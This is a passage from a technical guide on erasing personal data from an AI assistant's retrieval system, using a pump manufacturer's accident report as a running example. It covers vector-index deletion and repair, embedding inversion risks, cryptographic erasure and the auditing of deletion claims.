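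The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, whatever its format. The text of the accident report's chunks clearly qualifies. Their embeddings probably do too, since inversion attacks have recovered names from embeddings, and the company also holds the metadata linking these embeddings to the report. This is an inference from the definition and the attacks, but a company that deletes the text and keeps the embeddings would be taking an unnecessary legal risk.

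Whether model weights contain personal data is more contested. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Regulators must judge case by case how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from the model or obtain it through queries. If a developer trained a model on unlawfully processed data, a regulator can order corrective measures, up to erasing the model. Hamburg's data protection authority, by contrast, had argued in July 2024 that a language model doesn't store personal data and that erasure requests apply to the inputs and outputs of the system around it.

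The research on recovered knowledge matters legally under the EDPB's test. A company would struggle to call a model anonymous if a few minutes of fine-tuning made the model output the former employee's name again, at least if outsiders could obtain the weights. The pump manufacturer can avoid this problem for its own files by keeping personnel records, accident reports and logged questions out of any training and letting the assistant reach them only through the database.

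## Deleting a record, its copies and what was derived from it

Suppose the pump manufacturer keeps the accident report in the safety department's files but removes it completely from the assistant. One command deletes the dozen chunks, but removing their data from the disks, the backups and everything the language model generated from them takes much longer.

1. List the chunks. Search by the report's file identifier, then by the former employee's name, the date and the machine. The nearest neighbours of the report's chunks may also turn up the committee's minutes or the insurer's letter. Save all the identifiers, because they will be needed later to find answers and summaries made from these chunks.
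2. Block those identifiers from search in every index and replica, and exclude the file from ingestion. Otherwise, if the file stays in a folder that the ingestion software reads, the next nightly run will load it again.
3. Delete the text, embeddings and metadata, and make the database physically remove them.
4. Repair or rebuild the index.
5. Clear the cached answers and conversation histories that used the listed chunks, and the logged questions that name her, unless the company has a reason to keep them.
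6. Make the copies in backups unreadable, or set a date by which they will be gone.
7. Delete or rewrite the summaries, saved memories and other texts that the model derived from the report.

Blocking comes early because it takes minutes, while some of the later steps can take weeks.

### Why databases only mark a chunk as deleted

In the six-node graph from the first section, removing node D cut off E and F. Soft deletion, which takes almost no time, avoids this because a search can still pass through D but drops it from the results.

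Searches still spend effort on deleted nodes. Wu and colleagues explain that a search keeps a fixed number of candidates, and each deleted node among them takes the place of a live one. In a small test by Chakraborttii and colleagues, a search compared the question with about 673 vectors both before and after a soft deletion. If deleted nodes accumulate, search becomes slower or less accurate. Operators therefore have a reason to clean them up eventually, but only to maintain search quality, which a dozen deleted chunks don't noticeably affect.

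### Repairing the graph

The simplest repair connects each node that linked to D with the nodes that D linked to.

| Node | Links before | Links after removing D |
|---|---|---|
| C | B, D | B, E |
| E | D, F | C, F |
| F | E, D | E, C |

A search for 8.8 now goes from C to E to F and finds the right answer without D.

In a real index, this repair gives some nodes too many links, so the software has to remove some of the links. Singh, Subramanya and colleagues found in *FreshDiskANN* (2021) that the usual way of removing them damages the graph over time. They deleted and reinserted 5% of a million vectors 20 times. The index held the same vectors after each round, but searches found fewer and fewer of the right results because the graph was losing links.

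They solved this with a less strict rule for removing links. Let d be the distance between two nodes. The software removes the link from p to q only if p keeps a link to some node r for which

α × d(r, q) ≤ d(p, q)

Suppose q is 10 away from p and 9 away from r. With α = 1, the software removes the link between p and q because 9 is less than 10. With α = 1.2, it keeps the link because 1.2 × 9 is 10.8, which is more than 10. With α above 1, search quality stayed stable over 50 rounds, even when each round replaced half the index.

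FreshDiskANN makes these repairs in batches. It soft-deletes vectors at first and repairs the graph once deletions reach perhaps 1–10% of the index. For the pump manufacturer, 1% is 10,000 chunks, so if the company deleted one twelve-chunk document a day, the first repair would come after 833 days. A company that uses batch repair therefore needs a way to start a repair for a single erasure request.

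MERIT, the method that Wu and colleagues propose, repairs the graph at every deletion:

1. It marks the node as invalid, so that searches ignore it, and saves the node's list of outgoing links.
2. It runs a short search around the node to find others that link to it, then connects the neighbours on both sides with short links.
3. It raises the version number of the node's slot and removes the node. Every link stores the version number it was created with, so any old link that the search missed no longer matches, and later searches skip it.

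In tests on three collections of about a million vectors, MERIT deleted half of each collection in 0.03 to 0.10 milliseconds per vector, while FreshDiskANN's in-memory method took 0.63 to 0.65 milliseconds. After MERIT deleted 50 million of 100 million vectors, the share of correct results that searches found fell by less than about one percentage point.

These tests measure speed and search quality, so they don't show whether the deleted vector's bytes are gone from the disk. An old link can also stay in a neighbour's list until the software next rewrites that list. The link holds only an identifier and a version number, so it reveals far less than an embedding would.

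The pump manufacturer probably doesn't need either method. Singh and colleagues report that building a good HNSW index over 100 million vectors takes 1.5 to 2 hours on a 48-core machine, or about a minute per million. The company's long embeddings and possibly smaller server would slow a rebuild, but it should still finish overnight. Rebuilding from the remaining chunks also removes the accident report's influence on the links between other chunks, which a repair may not do.

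### When products remove the data

Database documentation often gives a condition for physical removal instead of a deadline. According to Qdrant's *Optimizer*, the database divides its data into segments and at first only marks a chunk as deleted. In the example configuration, a cleanup rebuilds a segment once it holds at least 1,000 chunks and more than 20% of them are marked. If the pump manufacturer's million chunks were split equally among eight segments, the cleanup would start only after more than 25,000 deletions in one segment, and deleting the accident report would account for at most 12 of them.

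Qdrant also drops marked chunks whenever it rebuilds a segment for another reason, such as merging small segments. But merging picks the smallest segments, and a two-year-old report is probably in a large one. An administrator can lower the 20% threshold or change a setting of the HNSW index. Changing the setting makes Qdrant rebuild every segment that has the old one, no matter how few chunks are marked.

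Weaviate cleans up much sooner by default. It marks deleted objects with records called tombstones and clears them from its HNSW index every 300 seconds, according to Weaviate's *Vector index*. But an administrator can set a minimum number of tombstones per cleanup, and Weaviate suggests one million as a starting point for a cluster with 300 million objects per shard. With a minimum that high, the tombstones for one person's records could remain uncleared for a long time.

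Deleting records from an index doesn't necessarily free disk space. In the forum thread *Storage Size Not Reducing After Deleting Content Chunks in Weaviate*, a user reported that storage stayed the same size after they deleted large volumes of chunks, even after cleanup. An administrator couldn't treat that deletion as finished, although the unchanged size doesn't prove that the old text was still readable.

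Other products follow the same pattern, with different conditions:

- Lucene, the search library inside Elasticsearch, marks a bit and recovers the space only when it merges segments, according to Elastic's *Lucene's Handling of Deleted Documents*. Words that appear only in deleted documents also stay in the index until then. The former employee's surname could be one of them.
- Milvus removes deleted entries through a background process. An older guide on DZone describes a setting that holds this process back for a chosen period so that users can search past versions of the data.
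- Oracle rebuilds its HNSW index after a certain percentage of changes and saves a full copy of the new graph to disk each time. The operator should check what happens to the previous copy.
- FAISS has no way to remove a vector from its HNSW index, so the operator has to build a new one.

The table the company loads its chunks from needs the same check. Databricks' *Remove unused data files with vacuum* warns that old data files might contain deleted records until someone runs the VACUUM command, which removes only files older than a set retention period.

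Even after a rebuild, the operating system may only mark the old file's space as free, leaving the bytes on the drive until something overwrites them. An erasure procedure should therefore state which process removes the data, what starts it, and the longest it can take. If the vendor can't give a maximum time, the company can schedule its own rebuild.

### What *Ghost Vectors* found on disk

In June 2026, Chakraborttii and colleagues published a test of what an attacker can read after a soft deletion. They put 5,000 Wikipedia articles, each cut to 512 characters, into ChromaDB, FAISS and Weaviate, and deleted 500 from each. The attacker can read the storage or a backup but doesn't use the database's normal interface.

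ChromaDB correctly returned nothing when queried for a deleted record. But its index file hadn't changed, and the researchers read all 500 vectors back from it with the open-source library that ChromaDB uses for its index. FAISS also returned every vector, because it can't delete any.

The evidence for Weaviate is much weaker. The researchers couldn't read the vectors in its file format, so they inferred from the files' growth from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes that the data was still there. Recording a deletion can enlarge a file whether or not the database later removes the data, and the study doesn't show what the files contained after Weaviate's regular cleanup.

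The researchers then used Vec2Text to turn deleted vectors back into text.

| Deleted records | What they recovered |
|---|---|
| 98 Wikipedia records about living people | 25.5% of personal names, 46.4% of places, 6.2% of organizations |
| 1,000 computer-generated patient records | 49.9% of surnames, 28.0% of diagnoses, 3.4% of drugs, no birth dates |
| 100 real notes from an intensive care unit | Almost nothing, with a ROUGE-L score below 0.01 |

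The Wikipedia figures come from conditions that favored the attack, because the inversion model was trained on similar text. Some correct names could also have come from related articles still in the database. To rule this out, the researchers examined 50 deleted records whose names and places appeared in no remaining record, and recovered at least one name or place from nine of them.

The patient records were synthetic, so they were more uniform than real notes. Still, Vec2Text didn't produce the surnames by chance. When the researchers gave it random vectors, 42% of its outputs contained a person's name, but none of those names was a patient's surname.

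The real notes were full of doctors' shorthand, which the inversion model had never learned. Further training on medical text raised the score from 0.005 to 0.077. A different text-generation method then raised it to 0.232, but only on the records that the researchers retained for that test. The study is therefore weak evidence that an attacker can read deleted hospital notes today, but much better evidence that the vectors survive. A thief who keeps a copy of the vectors can try again with a better inversion model.

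Deleted pictures were easier to identify than deleted text. After the researchers deleted 158 photographs of faces, a simple classifier with access to the remaining photographs identified the person in 99% of the deleted ones. If the company has embedded photographs from the accident report, they need the same treatment as the text.

Compressing the stored vectors by rounding each number to eight bits didn't prevent text recovery, and attacks still achieved 93% of the original Wikipedia recovery score. Recovery can also be fast, since one pass of Vec2Text took 31 milliseconds per record and produced nearly the full score. At that speed, all twelve chunks of the accident report would take less than half a second, although half-page chunks are longer than the texts in the test and harder to reconstruct.

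### Destroying the key instead of the data

Cryptographic erasure makes encrypted data unreadable by destroying its key. The company doesn't have to overwrite each encrypted copy or even know where it is, as long as no copy of the key survives.

Chakraborttii and colleagues propose a version called epoch key rotation. Each user's records have their own key, and an epoch is the period during which that key is current. When a user asks for deletion, the software encrypts that user's vectors with the current key, creates a new key for anything added later, and destroys the old one. It also signs a receipt. Encrypting 500 vectors took 2.5 milliseconds, and the inversion attack then recovered nothing.

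The weakness is that the software encrypts the vectors only when it deletes them. Suppose the company makes a backup on Monday night and deletes the accident report on Tuesday. The live copy becomes unreadable, but Monday's backup still contains the original, unencrypted vectors, so destroying the key doesn't affect them. The researchers concede that an attacker can still invert vectors copied before the key rotation.

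The comparison with rebuilding the index is therefore misleading. It assumes the attacker copied the index beforehand, so a full rebuild gets the same recovery score as doing nothing. Such an early copy would also defeat epoch keys. If the attacker gains access only after the deletion, a rebuild works too, provided it removes the old files and their contents from the disk. The rebuild took 2.25 seconds in the test, which is slower than using epoch keys, but the delay would hardly matter to a company with one erasure request.

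Encrypting each record when it is written closes the gap.

| Copy of the accident report's embeddings | Encrypted at deletion | Encrypted when written |
|---|---|---|
| Live storage after the deletion | Unreadable | Unreadable |
| Backup from the night before | Readable | Unreadable |
| Backup from a year before | Readable | Unreadable |
| Unencrypted copy taken from the server's memory before the deletion | Readable | Readable |

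To do this, the pump manufacturer could give every document its own key and use it to encrypt the text, embeddings and metadata of all the document's chunks. At twelve chunks per document, a million chunks come from about 83,000 documents, whose keys take up 2.7 megabytes. The search software would decrypt the embeddings into memory when it starts. Decrypting a million embeddings twice as long as those tested in *Ghost Vectors* would take about ten seconds at the encryption speed reported there.

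One key for the whole company would be useless here, because destroying it would erase everything. A key per person works for conversation histories but not for a report that names two people.

The HNSW graph needs separate treatment because it combines links from every document. The company can encrypt the graph file under a separate key. After removing the report, it builds a new graph with a new key and destroys the old key, which also makes old copies of the graph unreadable. If the company only encrypted the report's vectors and left their nodes in place, the links would still point to the most similar chunks, and a thief could use them to guess the report's subject. Encrypted vectors left in the graph also make search less accurate. In the *Ghost Vectors* test, they reduced the share of correct results in the top ten to 90.4%.

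### Backups of the data and of the keys

A company that encrypts records when it writes them has to back up its keys, because losing the key store would make the entire knowledge base unreadable. But restoring the backup can bring back a key that the company meant to destroy.

The solution is to keep key backups separate from data backups and for a much shorter time. Suppose the company keeps data backups for a year and key backups for seven days. If it destroys the accident report's key on 7 December, the last backup of that key expires on 14 December, after which the report is unreadable in every data backup. Without encryption, the company would have to wait until the following December for the last backup of the report to expire.

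The key store needs the same scrutiny as the vector database. Chakraborttii and colleagues point out that SQLite, a small database built into many applications, doesn't overwrite deleted rows, so a deleted key can remain in the file. They recommend a separate key service or dedicated hardware.

Most companies already have years of unencrypted backups. Editing one file inside a large backup is often impractical and can damage the backup, so it is usually more realistic to let old backups expire on schedule and restrict access to them until then. The company should also keep the list of deleted identifiers outside the backups, so that it can delete those records again after a restore. The list should contain random identifiers and no names, or it will become another record of who asked for erasure.

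### What the model wrote from the report

Chunks in a restored backup can be found by their original identifiers, but text that the model wrote from them has new identifiers and often new wording. The assistant may have used an injury report to write a monthly safety summary and a saved note such as "line 3 had an injury in the spring", and then written a yearly overview based on the monthly summaries. Deleting the report does not delete any of these.

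If the software recorded which chunks were in the prompt each time it saved a new text, the company can use that record to find the texts the model derived from the deleted report. For older texts without such a record, the access log may show which answers used the report, and someone will have to search the rest for names and descriptions from it. The company should then delete the derived texts and have the model write new versions from the remaining sources.

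Memory software can also retain text after the memory containing it is deleted. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) tested mem0, an open-source tool that gives AI agents a long-term memory. They gave it six messages containing three secrets, from which it wrote 11 memories. They then searched for memories about each secret and deleted every match. No remaining memory mentioned a secret, but all three secrets were still in mem0's files, partly because its history database deliberately keeps the text of deleted memories.

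### LinEra

LinEra, a method Ameur and colleagues proposed in November 2026, makes derived texts unreadable without having to find them. It encrypts each text when it is written and computes a derived text's key from the keys of everything the model read while writing it.

Suppose the model writes a monthly summary from a chunk of the accident report and a page of the manual, and later writes a yearly overview from the monthly summary. With H as a function that mixes keys and can't be reversed, the keys are

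summary key = H(report key, manual key, the summary's own secret)

overview key = H(summary key, the overview's own secret)

If the company destroys the report key, nobody can compute the summary key, and without the summary key nobody can compute the overview key. The summary and the overview become unreadable, including their copies in backups. The manual page has its own key and stays readable.

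LinEra computes these source keys from a tree of secret numbers, called seeds, instead of storing each key. Each seed produces the two below it, and the bottom row supplies the keys. With four sources, the software can delete source 3's key by keeping only the seed above sources 1 and 2 and the key of source 4, and deleting everything else, including the top seed. It can still obtain the keys of sources 1, 2 and 4, but not that of source 3. LinEra's tree has 32 levels, so deleting one source's key adds at most 32 seeds to storage, or about 1.3 kilobytes.

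In the memory tests, the embeddings are encrypted in groups of up to 64, and each group's key depends on the keys of all its members. To delete embeddings, the software decrypts the affected groups, destroys the deleted members' keys, and encrypts the groups again with only the remaining members. Old copies of those groups become unreadable.

To test this, Ameur and colleagues planted 35 secrets, such as door codes, in recorded conversations with 2,795 messages. A small language model wrote 967 summaries and facts from the conversations. The researchers then asked each system to forget the 35 messages containing the secrets and gave an attacker every file and all the current keys.

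| Method | Exact secret found in the files | Any trace recovered | Items erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deletion | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 | 35 |
| A separate key for each item | 14 | 22 | 35 |
| Epoch keys | 14 | 22 | 35 |
| LinEra, counting only the three most similar inputs | 0 | 3 | 56 |
| LinEra, counting everything the model read | 0 | 0 | 526 |

The figure of 22 includes cases in which a surviving summary mentioned the subject, such as "door code", without the number. In 14 cases the model had copied the exact secret into another text. In a larger test with 71 secrets and a stronger model, exact copies of 60 survived. Using an ordinary key for each item left some trace of 67, and LinEra again left none.

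This comparison also uses a better version of epoch keys than the original proposal, because Ameur and colleagues encrypted the data when it was written. Even so, destroying a message's key did not affect the summary made from that message.

The fourth row shows why LinEra has to count everything in the prompt as a source. Counting only the three most similar inputs as likely sources erased far fewer texts but missed three summaries that mentioned a forgotten subject.

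### How much else disappears

Counting everything the model read also erases summaries that contain nothing from the forgotten message. Suppose users ask the company to forget a share p of all inputs, chosen at random, and the model wrote a summary from f inputs. Each input escapes deletion with a probability of 1 − p, and the summary survives only if all f of them do:

probability of survival = (1 − p)^f

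With p = 1% and f = 4, about 4% of such summaries disappear (1 − 0.99⁴). With f = 137, about 75% disappear.

| Inputs behind each text | Texts erased when 1% of inputs are forgotten | When 10% are forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 4 | 4% | 34% |
| 16 | 15% | 81% |
| 50 | 39% | 99% |
| 137 | 75% | Practically all |

The measurements fit this formula well. When the model wrote from whole conversation sessions and also read earlier summaries, each text depended on 167 inputs on average, and forgetting 1% of inputs erased 74.8% of the texts. The formula gives 81% if every text has exactly 167 inputs. The measured figure is lower because the number of inputs varied, and texts with few inputs survived more often.

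Writing from smaller amounts of material reduces the loss. On two of the conversations, forgetting 1% of inputs removed 64.4% of the texts written from whole sessions, compared with 3.9% of the facts the same model wrote from four messages at a time. Answers based on those facts also scored higher on word overlap with the right answers, at 24.1 out of 100 compared with 12.9. But the model was more likely to copy secrets word for word from short passages, so a system that writes this way without LinEra could leak more.

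The company can also have the model rewrite the lost texts from the inputs that remain. In the larger test, forgetting 1% of the messages lowered the answer score from 27.8 to 13.8. Rewriting the summaries of 169 sessions took 19 minutes and brought the score back to 27.9.

A single erasure request would cause little loss at the pump manufacturer. Twelve chunks are 0.0012% of a million, and even a summary with 137 randomly chosen inputs would have only a 0.16% chance of including one of them. But the model doesn't read chunks at random, and a collection of safety summaries would lose a much larger share. Losses from successive requests also add up if nobody rewrites the lost summaries.

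A backup of LinEra's secret seeds from before the deletion would allow the destroyed keys to be restored, so seed backups need the same short retention as other key backups. The record of which text came from which source isn't encrypted, so a thief could see that a deleted item once had three summaries. The software also needs access to the model's entire prompt, because if a tool brings in text by another route, the keys would not account for that text.

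LinEra can't be added to old summaries, because a summary's key has to depend on its sources from the start, so the pump manufacturer would have to write those summaries again. If the committee's minutes repeat the facts of the accident, they are a separate source with their own key, and the company still has to find them and decide whether to delete them.

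## Checking and proving that a deletion took place

Suppose the pump manufacturer writes to the former employee that it has deleted her data from the assistant. She cannot check this, and the statement could mean any of four things, which the table lists from the weakest claim to the strongest.

| Claim | Test | Who can run it | What the tester has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search returns the record | Ask for it by identifier and by subject, before and after | Anyone whose account could retrieve it before | That other accounts and routes behave the same way |
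| No search reads the record | Compare the vectors that searches scored with the list of deleted ones | The operator, or an auditor who gets the search traces | That the traces are genuine and complete |
| The record is gone from storage | Look for its text and embedding in the raw files | Somebody with access to the disks | That the operator has shown every disk |
| No copy or derivative remains | Search backups, logs and summaries, and question the assistant | The operator and an auditor together | Everybody who ever had access to the data |

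Vector databases usually stop returning a record once it has been deleted. For *Ghost Echoes*, researchers at Trinity College in Hartford ran 270 deletion trials across five vector databases, and no deleted record appeared in the top 40 results. They first checked that each record ranked first for its query, because a record's absence means little if the query never found it. They also waited two to five seconds before searching the cloud databases again, since a deletion can take that long to reach every server.

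### Whether the search still reads the record

A search may still compare questions with a soft-deleted chunk before dropping it. Culatana and Li (2026), in *Beyond Output Filtering*, present a method called TSD-AUDIT for detecting this. They loaded 114,516 text embeddings into an unmodified copy of FAISS, deleted 70% of them and read the number of distance computations from FAISS's own counter. These are the figures when the deletions were concentrated in one region of the collection:

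| Method | Distance computations | Deleted records returned | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search everything, then drop deleted records | 1,535,152 | 0 | Failed |
| FAISS's built-in filter | 1,535,152 | 0 | Failed |
| Index rebuilt from the remaining records | 2,124,533 | 0 | Passed |

The identical counts show that filtering out deleted vectors with the built-in filter saves no distance computations. The rebuilt index needed more computations, although all of them involved live records. An auditor therefore can't tell from the count alone whether a search still uses deleted vectors, and needs to know which vectors it scored.

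Culatana and Li checked whether searches still scored deleted vectors by replaying them in code that recorded each scored vector. The replay returned the same top ten results as FAISS and made 98% as many distance computations. The soft-deleted index had scored at least one deleted vector in all 100 audited queries, which is unsurprising because 70% of the collection had been deleted. To catch a dozen deleted chunks among a million, an auditor should ask questions very close to the accident report.

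### What the TSD-AUDIT certificate contains

The certificate contains a hash of the list of deleted records, hashes of a sample of search traces, and a verdict on whether the traces include any deleted record. In the six-node graph from the first section, with D soft-deleted, a search for 8.8 computes scores for A, C, B, D, E and F. D is on the deleted list, so the certificate fails. After the repair that links C to E, the search scores only A, C, B, E and F, and the certificate passes. An outside verifier can recompute the hashes and compare the lists without running the database.

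TSD-AUDIT can also stop the search from reading deleted vectors. It checks that a record is live when it chooses a starting point, before it scores a neighbour, and when it takes a candidate from the queue. It then reconnects the graph through live records only. When the deletions were concentrated in one region, this method found more of the true top ten than FAISS's filter did, by 16.2 percentage points with 70% deleted and 42.2 points with 90% deleted. With random deletions it had no advantage. A full rebuild found at least 97% of the true top ten in every case, so a company that can rebuild overnight has little need for the repair.

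The certificate is designed to catch mistakes by an honest operator. A dishonest operator could remove D from the trace before hashing it, and the verifier would see matching hashes and no overlap. Culatana and Li leave this problem to future work and suggest trusted hardware or a public log. The certificate also doesn't show that D was erased from storage, since D's embedding can remain on the disk even when a search skips it.

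### Looking for the record on the disk

To check storage, an auditor can save the record's embedding before the deletion and search the raw files for the same bytes afterwards. Even a short stretch of an embedding is distinctive enough to identify it. Compression, rounding or an unfamiliar file format can hide the bytes, so the auditor should first check that the same tool can find a record that is still live. If it can't, failing to find the deleted record is not evidence that the record is gone.

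### What *Ghost Echoes* measured

*Ghost Echoes* argues that a deleted record can keep influencing results even when no search returns it. The researchers stored 500 invented personal records in ChromaDB. For each of 18 target records, they ran a query that ranked it first and calculated the average position, or centroid, of the top five embeddings. They then deleted the record and ran the query again.

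Deleting the target record moved the centroid by a median of 0.1522, while deleting a different record on the same subject moved it by 0.0412. Deleting the target had the larger effect in 53 of 54 comparisons. The researchers call this a failure of semantic erasure.

However, even a perfect deletion shifts the results, because another record takes the free place. If x is the deleted record's embedding, n is the replacement's, and the other four results stay the same, then

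shift = |x − n| / 5

A shift of 0.1522 corresponds to a distance of 0.761, or a cosine similarity of 0.71 for embeddings of length 1. That similarity would be ordinary for two records on the same subject. The comparison deletion removed a record from outside the top five, so the top five did not change.

The paper's rebuild test is the best evidence against its conclusion. The researchers rebuilt the index from scratch without the deleted records and measured 0.1522 again, with the same confidence interval. An index that never contained those records has no links left over from them, so the measure most likely picks up their absence.

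The researchers reply that a rebuild "cannot restore the counterfactual index layout that would have existed" if nobody had ever inserted the record. But building an index from the other records would produce that layout. Insertion order and random choices can make two builds differ, even if the record never existed.

Their proposed repair restores the links that the neighbours had before the record arrived, and it reportedly reduced the shift to 0.0012. By the formula above, the record that replaces the deleted one as the top result would need a similarity of more than 0.9999 to it. This figure is also hard to explain unless the researchers measured the shift from a different starting point.

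### The control that would settle it

The researchers define successful erasure as results that match those of an index that never held the record. They say nobody can observe such an index in a deployed system, which is true, but they could have built one from their 500 invented records. The test needs three kinds of index:

1. One that receives all the records and then deletes the target.
2. One that receives the same records in the same order, with the same random seed, but never the target.
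3. Several more that never receive the target and use different seeds, to show how much results vary by chance.

If the index after the deletion differs from one built without the target by more than chance variation, the deletion has left a residue. A residue may well exist, because a record influences the links around it. The shift of 0.0412 could be a sign of one, since deleting a record outside the top five would cause no shift in an exact search.

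*Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) defines deletion by a similar comparison with a world where the system never received the data. Its storage example uses a history-independent dictionary, whose internal state depends only on its current contents. An HNSW graph lacks this property. A company can get close to it by rebuilding the graph from the remaining chunks in a fixed order, with a fixed seed and on a single thread. An auditor who repeats the build should then get the same file.

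An attack based on the shift is also not very reliable, since detection with five queries was 61.1% accurate. The attacker needs results from before the deletion, and someone who kept those may already have the record.

### Timing signals

Chakraborttii and colleagues report that search times can show whether a record is really gone. In a FAISS index of 1,000 embeddings, a search took 34.8 microseconds before and after a soft deletion, but 33.3 microseconds after a true deletion. The number of distance computations fell by only 0.4%, from 672.7 to 669.9, too little to explain the 4.3% speedup.

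*Ghost Echoes* reports a delay of 15.69 milliseconds on cloud databases and attributes it to searches passing through deleted nodes. About 450 complete searches in the FAISS test would fit in that time, so passing through a few extra nodes is unlikely to explain it. Server load or background cleanup seems more plausible.

Culatana and Li argue that clients can't exploit the search's reading of deleted vectors, because a client who sees only identifiers and scores never finds the deleted record among them. They don't consider timing, so their argument doesn't refute the other two papers, but a 1.5-microsecond difference would be very hard to use over a network. If delays vary with a standard deviation of one millisecond, an attacker would need about 7 million timings of each kind to detect the difference reliably. The attacker would then know how the company had deleted something, but not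 what it said. On this evidence, timing is a much smaller risk than a readable copy on a disk.

### Asking the system what it still knows

An auditor can look for surviving derivatives by questioning the assistant, if there is something to compare its answers with. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) use the kind of control that *Ghost Echoes* lacks. They give one AI agent a message containing an invented code, let the software write a summary, delete the message and then ask for the code. The control agent goes through the same steps but never receives the code.

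With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, one direct question recovered the code from the first agent in about two thirds of cases. The agent that hadn't received the code never produced it. The summaries were the messages joined word for word, so they always contained the code. The result therefore shows how readily a model repeats what is in a summary, but not how often real summaries retain a secret.

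Three models reconstructed the code in 62–99% of cases when only its parts remained, in separate records with a public rule for combining them, so searching the files for the complete code would not have been enough to confirm its deletion. Recovery fell to zero when the software removed or rewrote every summary derived from the deleted message, but this software had a complete record of those summaries.

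Saleh and colleagues also found that the scoring program marked some replies as failures even though they contained the right code, because the model had put the code in a field the program did not read. An auditor should therefore search the whole reply. Trying many wordings of a question may be less useful than looking for other documents with the same facts. In their audit of deleted facts, Raeesi and Roed found that the wording had little independent effect once the supporting evidence was gone.

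### Signed receipts

A company can give the former employee a signed statement that it has deleted her data. The epoch key scheme from Chakraborttii and colleagues produces one automatically. It hashes her user ID, the IDs of the old and new key periods, and the time, then signs the hash with the company's private key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature.

The hash doesn't cover the records or the destroyed key, so the company could issue the same receipt without encrypting or destroying anything. The receipt therefore isn't evidence of what happened on the disk, but it is still useful in a dispute, because the company signed it and can't easily deny having made the statement.

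*SuperLocalMemory 4.0* describes software that does more checking before it issues a receipt. It first records the request, and cancels the deletion if the recording fails. It then deletes the fact from three stores, queries their tables again, and marks the receipt complete only if the fact no longer appears in any of them. These queries don't inspect the free space on the disk. The software seals the receipt with a secret key from the same installation. Verifying the seal requires the same key, so anyone who can verify a receipt can also forge one.

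*VCT* (2026) describes receipts that users can check themselves after a chat session is deleted. The server replaces the session's entry in a Merkle tree with a deletion record and sends the user the old and new hashes. The user can confirm that the provider recorded the change, but the old session may still be in storage.

### Proofs that a record is absent

A company can also use a Merkle tree to prove that an identifier is missing from a published list. The company sorts the list before building the tree, as *Authenticated Key-Value Stores with Hardware Enclaves* (2019) explains. To show that chunk 0500 is absent, it proves that chunks 0415 and 0977 are next to each other, which leaves no place for 0500. For a million chunks, this takes two paths of about 20 hashes each, or 1,280 bytes.

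A sparse Merkle tree has a place for every possible hash, and nearly all the places are empty. An identifier's hash determines its place, so a proof that the identifier is absent from the tree shows that this place holds the default value. *F-PKI* (2021) gives the size of such a proof as 8 kilobytes before compression. Dahlberg, Pulls and Peeters (2016), in *Efficient Sparse Merkle Trees*, report that generating one takes less than 4 milliseconds.

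The mathematics is sound, but the company decides what goes on the list and could leave out a chunk that its database still holds. If somebody uploads the accident report again under a new identifier, the proof that the old identifier is absent remains valid.

Cryptographers have therefore developed ways to tie search results to a published version of the index. *V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) lets a user challenge a result. The service then has to prove that the agreed search procedure gives exactly that result on the published version, without revealing the rest of the collection. Checking the proof takes milliseconds. The method works with an index of clusters and compressed vectors, not with HNSW. It also doesn't establish which version is current, so the company needs something like a public log to ensure that everybody sees the same one.

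Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose VIDA for graph indexes in *Authenticated Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Outsourced Vector Databases*. VIDA lets the user repeat the search over a signed graph. A simple version of this would send the user every vector that the search scored, which came to 77.6 megabytes in a test with 3,072-dimensional embeddings. VIDA sends short cryptographic commitments instead and reduced transfer time by up to 99.2%.

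VIDA assumes that the data owner is honest and only the host might cheat. So the pump manufacturer could use it to check its cloud provider, but the former employee couldn't use it to check the manufacturer. Both methods show that a result follows from the published index, but not what else the server reads or keeps.

A certificate also describes the index at a single moment, and later additions can invalidate it. *What a Deletion Certificate Covers, and Where It Expires* (Ramesh, 2026) gives an example from a memory that assigns a weight to each stored item. Removing an item with zero weight didn't change the output. But after another item was added, the removed one would have had a weight of 0.033, so the guarantee no longer held. A certificate should therefore state its date and the version of the index it covers.

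### Trusted hardware

Trusted hardware can provide evidence that a particular program destroyed a key. *Accelerating Secure and Verifiable Data Deletion in Cloud Storage* (2023) describes SevDel, in which a cloud server encrypts each file inside Intel's SGX, a trusted execution environment, and keeps the key there. To delete the file, the server destroys the environment along with the key. The owner can require the server to prove that it encrypted a random sample of the file, and a program on a blockchain penalizes the provider if someone proves that the file has leaked.

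An auditor can use remote attestation to confirm which program is running and read its code to check that it never exports the key. This is stronger evidence than a receipt, because it doesn't rely only on the company's word.

The protection doesn't cover unencrypted copies. The safety department still has the original report, and the language model's provider may have received parts of it in prompts. The auditor also has to trust the chip maker.

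### Why nobody can prove that no other copy exists

Two companies that follow the same deletion procedure with the same software and hardware can give an auditor the same receipts, proofs and answers, even if an engineer at one of them had already copied the accident report's twelve embeddings to a memory stick. The copy takes up 74 kilobytes and affects none of this evidence, so the auditor cannot use the evidence to tell the companies apart.

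According to *Proving Erasure* (2019), deletion is generally hard to prove because copying ordinary digital information is undetectable. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) calls certified deletion by an ordinary cloud server "clearly impossible" without further assumptions, and describes two exceptions.

Someone who holds data generally can't prove that they kept no copy after deleting it, but there are two exceptions. The first is a device whose total memory is known and limited. A tester can make the device fill that memory with new random data and then return that data, which leaves no room for the old data. This doesn't help with a rented database, because a cloud provider can always add another disk. The second exception is information stored in quantum states, which nobody can copy without knowing them. This method can't be applied to a report that already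 exists as an ordinary file.

An auditor can therefore find a forbidden copy, but can't certify that none exists. The company can truthfully say that it searched the places it lists, using the methods it describes, and found nothing.

### A checklist for an auditor

1. Get the claim in writing. It should say which of the four kinds of deletion the company claims, for which records and systems, and on what date.
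2. Ask how the company compiled its list of chunks. Search independently for the person's name, the date, the machine and descriptions that would identify her without her name.
3. Plant an invented document weeks before the audit, with a unique phrase and valve number. Confirm that it reaches the index, a backup, the cache and a summary, then have the company delete it by its normal procedure. Ask the same questions about a second invented number that never entered the system.
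4. Try to retrieve the deleted records through every route, using an account that could read them before. Include file attachments, exports, graph searches and cached answers.
5. Ask for search traces for questions close to the deleted records, or for evidence that the company rebuilt the index. Find out who produced the traces and whether that person could have edited them.
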